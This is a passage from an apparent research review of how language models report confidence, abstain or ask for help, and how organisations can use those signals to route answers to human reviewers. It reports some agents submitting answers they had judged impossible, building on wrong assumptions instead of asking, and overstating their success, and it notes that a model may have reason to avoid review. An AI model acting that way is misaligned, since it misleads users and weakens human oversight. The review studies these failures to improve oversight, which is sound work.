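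The researchers inserted the same sentence whether the model was right or wrong, so a model that always followed it could do no better than chance. A model that judged its own work well would have ignored the doubt when its answer was right, but most of these models didn't. Even without the inserted sentence, they asked for help only slightly more often on questions they would get wrong than on questions they would get right (a median difference of 5.6 points). When the prompt offered a free expert who was always correct, they still answered alone on 19% to 96% of questions, depending mostly on the task.

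### Asking for help at a guaranteed loss

Other models ask when they shouldn't. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a right answer earned one point and a wrong one earned nothing, whether it came from the model or from an expert. A model that consulted the expert lost points to a fee and a charge for waiting. At the highest charge, 1.5 points, a correct expert answer left the model with −0.5 points at best, while its own wrong answer left it with 0. Asking therefore always scored lower than answering, however unsure the model was.

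All seven open models in the main experiment still asked for help, on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. In four of them, adding a small waiting penalty of 0.1 points raised the rate of asking by 12 to 14 percentage points. The models' rates of asking also depended little on how good the expert was. When asking carried no penalty and the expert's stated accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, a rule that maximised the score would have asked 42 to 72 percentage points more often, but the models' rates changed by between −4.3 and +5.6 percentage points.

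The models picked the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. When they had to combine accuracies and costs, however, they chose the better action only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time, where always asking or never asking for review would score 50%. Giving them the two expected scores raised this to between 83.4% and 99.7%. But in tests on three models, adding the same scores to the prompt for real questions lowered the accuracy of the models' own answers by 6 to 36 points in the original set-up.

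These seven models ran with reasoning switched off, and the results from DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju suggest that reasoning would help. In a wider survey of 46 models, including commercial ones, 16 clearly asked for review more than half the time at the highest charge, while for 18 there was no clear evidence of asking on more than 5% of trials.

### Scoring rules and rewards in the prompt

If developers want a model to abstain when it is unsure, they can write a scoring rule into the prompt. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) studied a rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0, and abstaining earns *t*, so a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds *t*. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models, taken from successive stages of training.

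With *t* at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. Raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 made the rule stricter and should have increased abstention, but it lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it. The models were responding to the mention of an alternative to answering, though an evaluator who saw only the 91% might conclude that they were obeying the rule.

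Telling models how likely their answers were to be right barely helped. Moon showed each model its own answer and the chance that it was right, then asked whether to give it. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly). Qwen3-14B, one of several extra models, reached 0.46, yet raising *t* hardly changed how often it abstained on its own questions. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as *t* rose, so the weakness may be smaller in the strongest models.

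Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *I-CALM* that rewarding abstention matters more than punishing errors. Their prompt asks the model to state its confidence, tells it the payoffs and lists five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." With payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, answering has a higher expected payoff than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 70%.

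They varied the payoffs for GPT-5 mini without the principles. Multiplying the penalty for a wrong answer by 100 should have moved the threshold to 99.4%, but the error rate among the answers it gave stayed at about 42%. Multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100, to 40 points, cut the error rate to 28.5%. A right answer earned only 1 point, so the model should always have abstained, but it still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right.

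Asking the model to state its confidence also mattered. When Zong and colleagues removed this request from the full prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 25% of the questions instead of 56%, and its abstentions separated wrong answers from right ones less well.

### Can models learn to ask?

Results from HiL-Bench, which tests whether agents notice that they need help, suggest that models can learn to ask, at least when information is missing. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, made vague or contradicted three to five necessary details in each. A database task might ask for "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent had to discover the gap while working and ask a simulated human a specific question. Given all the details at the start, leading models of early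 2026 solved 75% to 89% of tasks in at least one of three attempts, but they solved 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask.

GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 rarely asked, and instead built on wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a task was impossible, then submitted an answer anyway.

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with reinforcement learning on 120 tasks in each field. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that identified a real gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and received a final reward based on the share of gaps it found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something more general than a list of things to ask about.

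Scores have since risen sharply. In early December 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% and Grok 4.7 at 76.0%. Changes in the testing may explain part of the rise, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 24% in the paper and 38% on the leaderboard. Still, the tasks are nearly impossible to complete without asking for missing details, so the newest models must ask far more reliably than those from the spring.

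A model can notice a missing detail in its instructions more easily than a false belief of its own, because a false belief leaves no gap in the instructions to find. A high score on HiL-Bench is therefore little evidence that a model will flag a confidently wrong answer. Training models to weigh confidence against possible losses has worked less well. The training in You et al. cut the points that three models lost through bad choices by 59% to 87%, but the models became less consistent between situations where asking had the same expected value.

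Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but more than 90% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt. A later version, trained at four thresholds, answered less as the threshold rose, but adding the same line still stopped it from abstaining. A model that benefits from avoiding review has a further reason not to ask for it, as the previous section described.

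### Reading the score or letting the model choose

A study by You and colleagues directly compared models' own decisions about when to ask for help with those of an outside rule. Eight models answered trivia questions or passed them to a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The researchers recorded both answers to every question, so only the choice between them could affect the score. The rule consulted the larger model when the smaller model's stated confidence, corrected against known answers, was below the larger model's accuracy minus the penalty for consulting it. The rule earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices.

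A simpler rule, which used one accuracy figure for each model and ignored the confidence in individual answers, did equally well. Under any given costs, it sent the expert either every question or none, so the gain came from applying the costs correctly, not from picking out the doubtful answers. Applying the costs correctly is enough when an expert can take any number of questions, but not when choosing which 200 of 1,000 answers to review.

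Moon's outside rule used P(True), corrected against known answers. With *t* at 0.5, the models answered 46% of questions under this rule and got 71% of those right. With the "I abstain" line instead, they answered only 7% and scored clearly lower. At 0.75, the two methods' scores did not clearly differ. When Moon fitted the correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another with more obscure facts, the rule scored worse at 0.75 than never answering. In a separate test on OLMo 3, the rule lost points at 0.75 with 100 labelled answers and gained points with 200. An outside rule therefore needs labels from the kind of questions it will be used on, as the guarantees described earlier do.

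Models' own choices sometimes win. Zong and colleagues compared I-CALM with a threshold on stated confidence, set so that both answered the same share of questions:

| Model | Share answered | Wrong with outside threshold | Wrong with model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.4% | 32.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70.6% | 33.0% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.7% | 57.1% | 51.5% |

The paper reports an average improvement of 28.7% in how well abstentions separated wrong answers from right ones, but most of that came from Llama. The choice to abstain can evidently carry information that stated confidence lacks, which fits the finding by Kumaran and colleagues that more than one signal influences that choice. But an organisation using I-CALM can't directly set the share of answers that go to experts. It has to adjust the payoffs, check the resulting share, and repeat this whenever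 the model changes.

When choosing which finished answers to review, the organisation usually does better to apply its own threshold to a score than to rely on the model to ask for help. It can select exactly 200 answers, move the threshold when costs change, and check the result against labelled answers. Requests for help are more useful during a task, when there is no finished answer to score and the model may discover that it needs something only a person can supply. A system can use both methods by sending experts every question the model hands over, then using the remaining reviews for the lowest-scoring answers to the other questions.

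## Does confidence stay informative on tasks harder than those it was trained on?

An organisation has to set its confidence threshold using answers that somebody has already marked. These usually come from easier tasks than the answers that most need expert review. Studies of harder tasks often don't distinguish between three changes: harder questions of the same kind, a different subject, and a task that takes dozens of steps instead of a single answer.

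### The same threshold on harder questions

Difficulty alone can defeat a fixed threshold. Suppose a confidence trigger flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, which gives it an AUROC of 0.70. These are the results for 1,000 answers at two levels of accuracy:

| Accuracy | Answers flagged | Errors caught | Errors missed | Error rate of the unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 280 | 120 | 80 | 11% |
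| 30% | 480 | 420 | 280 | 54% |

The trigger separates right from wrong answers equally well in both rows. What changes is the number of errors it has to deal with. If $a$ is the model's accuracy, $h$ the share of wrong answers flagged and $f$ the share of right answers flagged, the odds that an unreviewed answer is wrong are

$$\frac{1-h}{1-f}\cdot\frac{1-a}{a}$$

The first fraction is 0.4/0.8, so this trigger halves the odds of an error among unflagged answers at any difficulty. Odds of 1 to 4 fall to 1 to 8, an error rate of 11%, but when the odds start at 7 to 3, more than half of the unflagged answers are still wrong. To hold the error rate at 11% on the harder questions while flagging only 20% of right answers, the trigger would have to catch 96% of the errors.

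The harder questions also require 480 reviews instead of 280. If experts still have time for only 280 and pick them at random from the flagged answers, they find 245 errors, and 63% of the unreviewed answers are wrong. These figures hold only if the confidence scores rank answers as well as before.

### Confidence moves less than accuracy

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for their confidence on five existing tests and a new one. The models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. They tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam and when judging whether supplied answers were made up. On science trivia and reading passages, all but the small Llama 3.1 8B were underconfident. Psychologists call this pattern of overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on easy ones the *hard-easy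 effect*, and have documented it in people since the 1970s.

Those tests differ in more than difficulty, so the team built LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. A model is given a person's sex and minimum age, predicts the age at death, and estimates the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables supply the actual probability. With a one-year margin, the models' confidence averaged 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, their confidence averaged 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%. Confidence therefore rose by 46 percentage points between the two margins, while the actual probability rose by 82.

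Overconfidence grew with difficulty much faster in some models than in others. On a scale where 0 means that confidence keeps pace with difficulty and 1 means that it doesn't respond to difficulty at all, the six ordinary chat models averaged 0.73, and Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996. The five reasoning models averaged 0.17. But difficulty is easy to see in LifeEval, where a one-year target is plainly narrower than a twenty-year one. The difficulty of a legal question is less obvious, so the good result for reasoning models may not carry over.

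Michael and colleagues favour an explanation based on regression to the mean. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does. This can happen even when a model reports its confidence as accurately as it can. Suppose a model answers 30% of hard questions and 90% of easy ones correctly, the two kinds are equally common, and it classifies a question's difficulty correctly only 75% of the time. It is then right on 75% of the questions it classifies as easy and 45% of those it classifies as hard, and it reports those figures as its confidence. Its average confidence is therefore 52.5% on the questions that are actually hard and 67.5% on those that are actually easy.

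This model is perfectly calibrated on the mixture of easy and hard questions. On the hard ones, it reports 45% confidence three times out of four and 75% the rest of the time, so its confidence averages 52.5% while its accuracy is 30%. On the easy ones, its confidence averages 67.5% and its accuracy is 90%. If the workload shifts to hard questions only, the model becomes overconfident by 22.5 points, even though it still forms its reports in the same way. An organisation can't prevent this by calibrating more carefully on the old mixture.

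Regression doesn't explain everything, because it would leave average confidence equal to average accuracy on the questions used to fit the model's reports, and these models were 9 points too confident overall. Michael and colleagues suggest that part of the excess comes from gaps in a model's knowledge that its confidence doesn't reflect.

### Trained confidence on harder mathematics

Training with calibration rewards might teach a model to lower its confidence when problems get harder. In the original RLCR experiments, calibration was much worse on questions unlike those used in training, but these questions mostly differed in both subject and difficulty. Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics and tested it on 16 sets of questions, half of them also mathematics (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, 2026).

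Accuracy was 39.1 points lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, but average confidence was only 9.7 points lower. The model was underconfident on MATH-500, the easier set, and overconfident by 23.0 points on MinervaMath, so the hard-easy effect was still present after training.

The team traces this to the confidence numbers the model wrote before reinforcement learning. Fewer than 5% of its answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, even though many were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model writes. If the model chooses between 0.95 and 0.50 and writes 0.50 with probability π, the push towards 0.50 is proportional to π(1 − π). This is 0.25 when π is 50% and 0.0099 when π is 1%, so the push is about 25 times weaker at 1%.

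The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The base model answers each question 50 times. As in DCPO, each answer's target confidence is the average of its own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of the 50 answers that were right. The training set contains the same number of answers at each target value, so the model gets used to stating low confidence as well as high. It learns reasoning from the right answers only, but learns to state confidence from all of them.

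These are the results on five of the tests, with the accuracy of the model that had only RLCR:

| Test | Accuracy | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, RLCR | ECE, with CalibSFT | AUROC, with CalibSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.8% | 0.075 | 0.765 | 0.039 | 0.899 |
| MinervaMath | 51.8% | 0.231 | 0.616 | 0.120 | 0.730 |
| AIME 2026 | 47.8% | 0.232 | 0.941 | 0.120 | 0.925 |
| LiveBench reasoning | 31.8% | 0.291 | 0.680 | 0.078 | 0.684 |
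| NQ-Open (factual questions) | 23.3% | 0.524 | 0.705 | 0.309 | 0.722 |

MinervaMath and AIME 2026 were about equally hard for the model, and it was about equally miscalibrated on both. But a review queue ordered by the model's confidence would work very well on AIME and poorly on MinervaMath, probably because AIME mixes problems the model nearly always solves with problems it almost never solves, and those are easy to tell apart. Average difficulty therefore doesn't determine how well confidence ranks answers, and the spread of difficulty probably matters more.

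When followed by reinforcement learning, CalibSFT lowered ECE on all five tests and raised average AUROC on the eight mathematics sets from 0.824 to 0.863. CalibSFT alone was less useful, as it cut the base model's ECE from 0.469 to 0.255 on the eight sets from other subjects but lowered its AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612.

### Other subjects

The model trained with RLCR averaged about 76% confidence on NQ-Open but got fewer than a quarter of the questions right, making it 52.4 points overconfident. Its average confidence on MinervaMath was almost the same, at about 75%, but it was right more than twice as often. A confidence threshold set on mathematics would therefore let most of the wrong factual answers through without review. However, the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on NQ-Open (AUROC 0.705) than on MinervaMath (0.616).

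The 29.1-point gap on LiveBench comes partly from the unfamiliar subject and partly from the training on mathematics, which made the model worse at the task. Qwen3-8B solved 52.9% of the reasoning problems before that training and 31.8% after RLCR. Ordinary RLVR caused a similar drop. The model's confidence did not fall enough to match its lower accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also looked for a confidence threshold that would keep errors below 20%, certified by a finite-sample bound. On the eight sets from other subjects, they found no such threshold for RLCR, so experts would have had to review every answer. With CalibSFT, they found one that accepted 20.3% of the answers without review.

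Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, tried a different remedy. Their model states its confidence twice, before reasoning and after answering. Training compares the early number with the share of the model's attempts at that question that succeed, and the late one with whether this particular answer is right. The team trained models of 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics and then tested the late number on three other kinds of question. For comparison they included CoCA-lite, a simplified version of a method that asks for confidence only before the reasoning. Each cell for the larger model shows ECE and then AUROC:

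| Test | Accuracy, CALIBER | CoCA-lite | RLCR | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits (mathematics, as in training) | 81.7% | 0.023, 0.508 | 0.029, 0.807 | 0.022, 0.797 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 58.0% | 0.190, 0.571 | 0.130, 0.618 | 0.025, 0.731 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 57.0% | 0.183, 0.495 | 0.144, 0.808 | 0.111, 0.857 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 4.9% | 0.756, 0.487 | 0.437, 0.670 | 0.399, 0.673 |

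CoCA-lite's accuracy and ECE on all four tests are consistent with a model that gives about 80% confidence to every answer. It was right 83% of the time on mathematics, so its confidence looked well calibrated there. On SimpleQA it was right only 5% of the time, and its ECE was 0.756. The problem was already visible in its AUROC on mathematics, which was 0.508, where 0.5 is chance.

CALIBER and RLCR both ranked answers slightly better on trivia than on mathematics, although they were trained only on mathematics. Confidence can therefore still help choose which answers to review when the subject is new. The smaller CALIBER model also did well on trivia, with an ECE of 0.082 and an AUROC of 0.809. On GPQA its ECE was still low, at 0.093, but its AUROC was only 0.585.

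No ranking could help much on SimpleQA, where 951 of 1,000 answers were wrong. Even if all 200 reviewed answers were errors, 751 errors would remain among the other 800. An organisation in that position would need to recognise that the whole category is too hard for the model and stop using it there, but it could not tell this from CALIBER's average confidence of roughly 45%.

Testing on familiar questions can also fail to show which training method will transfer. Finlay and colleagues swapped the two training targets, so that the early number had to predict the individual answer and the late number the group. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the swap barely changed ECE on mathematics (0.024 swapped, 0.028 normal), but it raised ECE on SimpleQA from 0.296 to 0.529.

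### Confidence copied from a teacher who can see the answer

Some training methods produce confidence that hardly varies with the subject. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, which may be a copy of the student that also receives helpful material, such as a correct solution. That material justifies the teacher's high confidence. The student learns to express the same confidence, but after training it has to answer without the material.

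Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, used one such method to train Qwen3-8B to choose and use software tools. Its stated confidence on those tasks averaged 99.6%, while 67.6% of its answers were right, giving an ECE of 0.321. On chemistry questions, which it had not trained on, accuracy was 36.7% and ECE rose to 0.599, which implies an average confidence of about 97%. Calibration therefore worsened mostly because accuracy fell while confidence barely changed.

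The study measures ranking by the chance that a right answer scores strictly higher than a wrong one, with no credit for ties. On chemistry, that chance was 0.353. AUROC gives ties half credit, so the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.68, depending on how often right and wrong answers tied.

To repair the confidence, Zhang and colleagues replace the teacher's number with the student's own success rate over several attempts at the question. This reduced the ECE on chemistry to 0.358 without any chemistry training. When the model trained on tools first and chemistry second, the replacement lowered the ECE on chemistry from 0.513 to 0.126 and raised the strict ranking score from 0.230 to 0.662. Chemistry training alone therefore lowered the ECE less than the replacement alone, and combining them lowered it by far the most.

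### Tasks with many steps

On a long task, a model's confidence in each step is a poor guide to whether the whole task will succeed, because small errors in that confidence compound. If a task has 50 independent steps that must all succeed, a 99% chance of success per step gives a 61% chance for the task, while a 98% chance per step gives 36%.

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an agent to state, at every step, its confidence that it would complete the task. The agent was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model working in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, where it completed about 20% of tasks. The reward compared each stated confidence with the eventual outcome. Across four versions of this reward, ECE over all steps fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790.

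Much of the improvement in ECE came from the agent learning to report low confidence overall, because it usually failed. Its average confidence dropped from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, and only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts.

AUROC can mislead here too. Failed attempts tend to run longer, so a late step suggests failure regardless of the confidence the agent reports. In a separate experiment on recorded runs, a predictor given only the step number and output length had an AUROC of 0.787 on ALFWorld, compared with 0.681 for the trained confidence. Hathidara therefore analyzed the opening steps separately and used two AUROCs. One measures whether the agent is more confident on tasks it tends to complete, and the other compares successful and failed attempts at the same task.

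After training, the agent's score for recognising which tasks it would fail rose from 0.825 to between 0.848 and 0.897, though only one of the four gains was clearly more than chance. It also recognised these tasks earlier. Its score for separating successful from failing attempts at the same task was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 afterwards, with no detectable improvement. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training improved this second score by 0.070 during the first three steps, but the benefit disappeared over the full run.

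This kind of confidence suits decisions made at the start, such as giving a task to a person instead of the agent. It is much less suited to interrupting an agent halfway or choosing which of several finished attempts an expert should inspect. The test tasks were new examples from the same simulations, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent trained on short tasks can judge much longer ones.

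Another option is to leave the agent unchanged and train a separate program to judge its record. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, reduce each run to 48 numbers that describe how token probabilities vary within and between steps, and fit a simple formula to runs with known outcomes. On GPQA, the formula had an ECE of 0.102 and an AUROC of 0.706, compared with 0.454 and 0.593 for the agents' stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of expert questions, the formula reduced ECE from 0.656 to 0.031 but raised AUROC only from 0.614 to 0.644. Its scores on that exam reflected how often the agents failed, but did little to distinguish failed runs from successful ones.

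A version fitted to several datasets had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the methods compared on GAIA, a set of agent tasks left out of its training. The others needed labelled runs from each test. The labels came from another language model, which agreed with human experts on 90% to 95% of a checked sample. An ECE of 0.031 is smaller than that 5% to 10% disagreement rate, so it partly measures agreement with the labelling model.

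### When nobody can mark the hard answers

Every repair described so far needs answers that somebody can mark as right or wrong. Experts are least able to do this on the tasks where a model's confidence most needs testing, and their mistakes have the same effect as the faulty grader's described earlier. If a model gets 30% of some very hard questions right, and experts reject 10% of its right answers but accept 40% of its wrong ones, they approve 55% of its answers. A model that reports 55% confidence would then look perfectly calibrated, though it is 25 points overconfident.

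If the organisation resets its threshold using these marks, it builds the experts' mistakes into the rule. Random audits don't solve the problem, because the same experts mark the audited answers. More labels only give a more precise estimate of how often experts approve of the unreviewed answers, and a finite-sample guarantee would apply to that approval rate rather than to how often the answers are right.

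Without labels, an organisation can still track some measures, such as the share of answers flagged, which rose from 28% to 48% in the opening example. If the trigger still flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, a rate of 48% implies an accuracy of 30%. But if accuracy is 30% and the trigger now flags only 45% of wrong answers, because the harder mistakes show fewer signs of uncertainty, the rate will be 37.5% and the same calculation will wrongly give an accuracy of 56%. The organisation needs labels to find out whether the trigger still flags the same share of wrong answers.

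Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, tried to train a correctness probe using only easy questions. If the model nearly always answers these correctly, the probe has hardly any errors to learn from and predicts success everywhere. The researchers therefore created a weakened copy of the model that makes mistakes on easy questions. Methods included *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network, and *unlearning*, which trains the model to do worse on chosen examples. They fitted the probe to the weakened copy and then applied it to the original model on hard questions, whose answers they had held back.

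These are the results with dropout for probes that read the model's activations after it had answered:

| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE, ordinary probe | AUROC, ordinary probe | ECE, dropout | AUROC, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPQA | 24.7% | 0.551 | 0.685 | 0.179 | 0.624 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | 36.6% | 0.455 | 0.741 | 0.100 | 0.708 |
| Phi-4, GPQA | 55.1% | 0.399 | 0.591 | 0.237 | 0.574 |
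| Phi-4, MMLU-Pro | 68.0% | 0.261 | 0.683 | 0.086 | 0.655 |

In every row, calibration improved but ranking got slightly worse. AUROC fell in 6 of the 12 comparisons with dropout. Training on artificial mistakes made the probe more cautious but no better at picking out real ones. On easy science questions, where Phi-4 was right 97.9% of the time, the same probe's ECE rose from 0.008 to 0.181, which also suggests that it had mainly lowered its scores. The method could help estimate how many errors are getting through, but it would do little to improve a ranked review queue.

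### Experiments with held-back answers

Researchers can simulate missing labels by using questions with reliable answers and hiding those answers until the end. In the simplest version, they sort questions of one kind by difficulty, fit the trigger on the easier half, fix the threshold, and only then reveal the answers to the harder half. Hager and colleagues did something similar for probes, though their hard questions came from different datasets. The same design would work for stated confidence and sample agreement. Researchers should report the error rate among unreviewed answers, the errors caught with a fixed number of reviews, and ECE and AUROC at each level of difficulty.

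A second experiment could test the marking by having non-specialists mark answers to GPQA questions, which already have solutions written by specialists. Their marks would give one threshold and the specialists' solutions another. Applying both thresholds to new questions would show how many extra errors reach users because the markers lacked expertise. Repeating the experiment with more knowledgeable markers would show how accurate the marks must be to be worth using.

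For long tasks, researchers could train an agent on short runs and withhold the outcomes of longer ones. They would need several attempts at each task, as in Hathidara's comparison, to tell whether the agent detects a failing attempt or merely a hard task. Predictions about future events are another source of hidden answers. In Bereket and Leskovec's gene experiments, for example, nobody could mark the predictions just by reading them, but laboratory results showed whether they were correct.

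Suitable questions are expensive to create and don't stay hard for long. Hager and colleagues put the cost of creating GPQA at about $120,000, and note that the best accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam rose from below 10% to over 60% within a year of its release. Any set with known answers also leaves out problems that nobody can yet solve or check. A trigger that passes a test on held-back answers could therefore still fail on those problems, although one that fails the test is unlikely to be safe on them.

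## What has happened when these signals chose what people checked?

Most of the studies in this section had no human reviewers. The researchers took cases with known answers, used the model's confidence to pick some of them, and assumed that a person would correct every error in those cases. This shows how many errors would reach a reviewer. The two studies that used real people's answers found much smaller gains than that assumption would suggest.

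### Disaster tweets and an imaginary manager

dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection*, tested whether language models could pick the tweets that a disaster manager should double-check. Four models labelled 6,000 tweets from 16 earthquakes, storms, floods and wildfires. In one task they decided whether a tweet was useful for humanitarian aid, and in the other they chose the kind of information it contained, such as damage or casualties. Each model then stated the probability that each label was right, and the fifth of the labels with the lowest probabilities formed the check set.

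No manager took part. The team counted every label in the check set as corrected and acknowledges that this is probably too optimistic. The published accuracies before and after this imaginary review imply that the check sets contained these shares of all errors, pooled over the events in each task:

| Model | Useful for aid or not | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 50% | about 62% |
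| GPT-4o mini | about 42% | about 50% |
| Mistral 7B | about 26% | 35% to 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 25% | about 32% |
| Random choice | 20% | 20% |

The figures are approximate, because one of GPT-4o's published accuracies is slightly higher than is possible with a check set of this size, and two of Mistral's differ between the paper's tables. Still, with the two GPT models, the manager saw at least twice as many errors as they would have with random choice. For the small models, the gain on the first task was only about five or six percentage points.

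Even when these signals beat random choice at selecting answers for review, the system wasn't always worth using. On tweets about a California earthquake, GPT-4o mini reached only 80% accuracy even after perfect review of the selected answers. Giving every tweet the more common label would have been right 84% of the time.

The team also gave each model a list of up to 100 labelled tweets and asked it to pick the doubtful ones, which takes far fewer calls. With the longest lists, GPT-4o caught more errors this way on the first task (about 59%) and fewer on the second (about 47%). But its choices changed when the team shuffled the list, and all the models sometimes returned the wrong number of tweets or altered their identifiers.

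The researchers read some of the chosen tweets and found that many contained several kinds of information and could fit more than one label. A manager might have disagreed with the official label on those, so the assumption of perfect correction is weakest for the tweets the trigger selects.

### Brain scans from patients and healthy volunteers

In *Answer or Defer?* (2026), Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues asked eight models that read images and text whether single slices of brain scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. The 3,888 slices came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and from healthy volunteers. No clinician reviewed the slices that the models were unsure about. The reference answers for the patients' slices came from existing outlines of tumour and treatment-related change, and the team counted every volunteer's slice as normal.

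On the patients' slices, no confidence threshold kept errors to 5% of any model's accepted answers, even when the researchers picked the threshold after seeing the results. With a 10% limit, they could accept Gemma-4-12B's answers on 24.4% of the slices, and no other model's on more than 2.5%. Clinicians would have had to read the other 76% or so to catch at least 93% of Gemma's errors, while a random 76% of the slices would contain about 76% of them.

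The cause was that confidence depended mainly on which answer the model gave. Gemma's average confidence was 0.97 when it reported a tumour, whether it was right or wrong, and 0.905 when it reported none, again whether it was right or wrong. The team separates this effect from real knowledge of errors by splitting the covariance between confidence $c$ and correctness $z$:

$$\text{Cov}(c,z)=q(1-q)(\mu_1-\mu_0)(\text{PPV}-\text{NPV})+\text{within-answer terms}$$

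Here $q$ is the share of "yes" answers, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average confidences in "yes" and "no", and PPV and NPV are the shares of "yes" and "no" answers that are right. The within-answer terms are positive if the model is more confident in its right "yes" answers than in its wrong ones, and likewise for "no".

For Gemma, $\mu_1-\mu_0$ is about 0.065. Among the patients, 83% of its "yes" answers and 44% of its "no" answers were right, so the first term is positive. Among healthy people, every "yes" is wrong and every "no" is right, so the same difference makes the first term negative. The correlation between confidence and correctness changed sign between the two groups for all eight models, though for some models it was close to zero.

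A simplified trigger shows what this does to a review queue. Suppose Gemma's confidence depended only on its answer, and the threshold lay between the two levels, so that clinicians received every "no":

| Measure | Glioma patients | Healthy volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of slices reviewed | 48% | 52.5% |
| Share of errors caught | 75% | 0% |
| Share caught by random choice of the same size | 48% | 52.5% |

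Among the volunteers, all the errors are false alarms, and Gemma gives them with its higher level of confidence. A hospital that tested the trigger on its cancer patients and then used it for general screening would do far worse than by picking slices at random.

The two sets of scans also came from different machines, so the team recalculated the results using only the patients' slices and varied the proportion that showed a tumour. Gemma's "yes" answers were wrong 17% of the time when 70% of the slices showed a tumour, and 81% of the time when 10% did.

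Confidence also gave little warning of the tumours the models were most likely to miss. Qwen3.6-27B found the largest lesions nearly twice as often as the smallest, but its average confidence rose only from 0.95 to 0.96. Some apparent errors may come from the labels, since an outline drawn from several kinds of scan can mark something that is invisible on the one slice a model saw. But when the team rechecked four models using only large lesions and clearly separate normal slices, the result at the 5% limit did not change.

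### Software, where agents expect to succeed

The usefulness of confidence also depends on the type of work. In a test of 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, stated confidence was useful on question-answering benchmarks but of little use on software engineering. Because the test covered only two models and four benchmarks, the difference between the two types of work is more reliable than the exact figures. A comparison of stated confidence with agreement between repeated answers used only 110 cases.

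*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports a similar problem in newer coding agents. On 100 programming tasks, agents based on GPT-5.2-Codex judged finished work and predicted a 73% success rate, but the actual rate was 35%. The predictions might still have been useful for ranking the work.

### Sales quotes with a person as the last stage

In *LoMASA*, Liu and Du (2026) built a sales assistant that decides whether to commit to a price after a customer asks for a change. Ordinary software calculates the prices and sends a manager any quote that breaks a fixed rule, such as one with a discount above 8%. For the other quotes, a language model chooses an answer, and the software reads the model's confidence from the probabilities of the answer options. If confidence is low, the case goes to a second model, and if that model's confidence is also low, to the salesperson.

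The test used 1,512 decisions in simulated negotiations, and no salesperson took part. Fixed rules sent 643 decisions to the manager. Of the other 869, the system settled 574 and left 295 for the salesperson.

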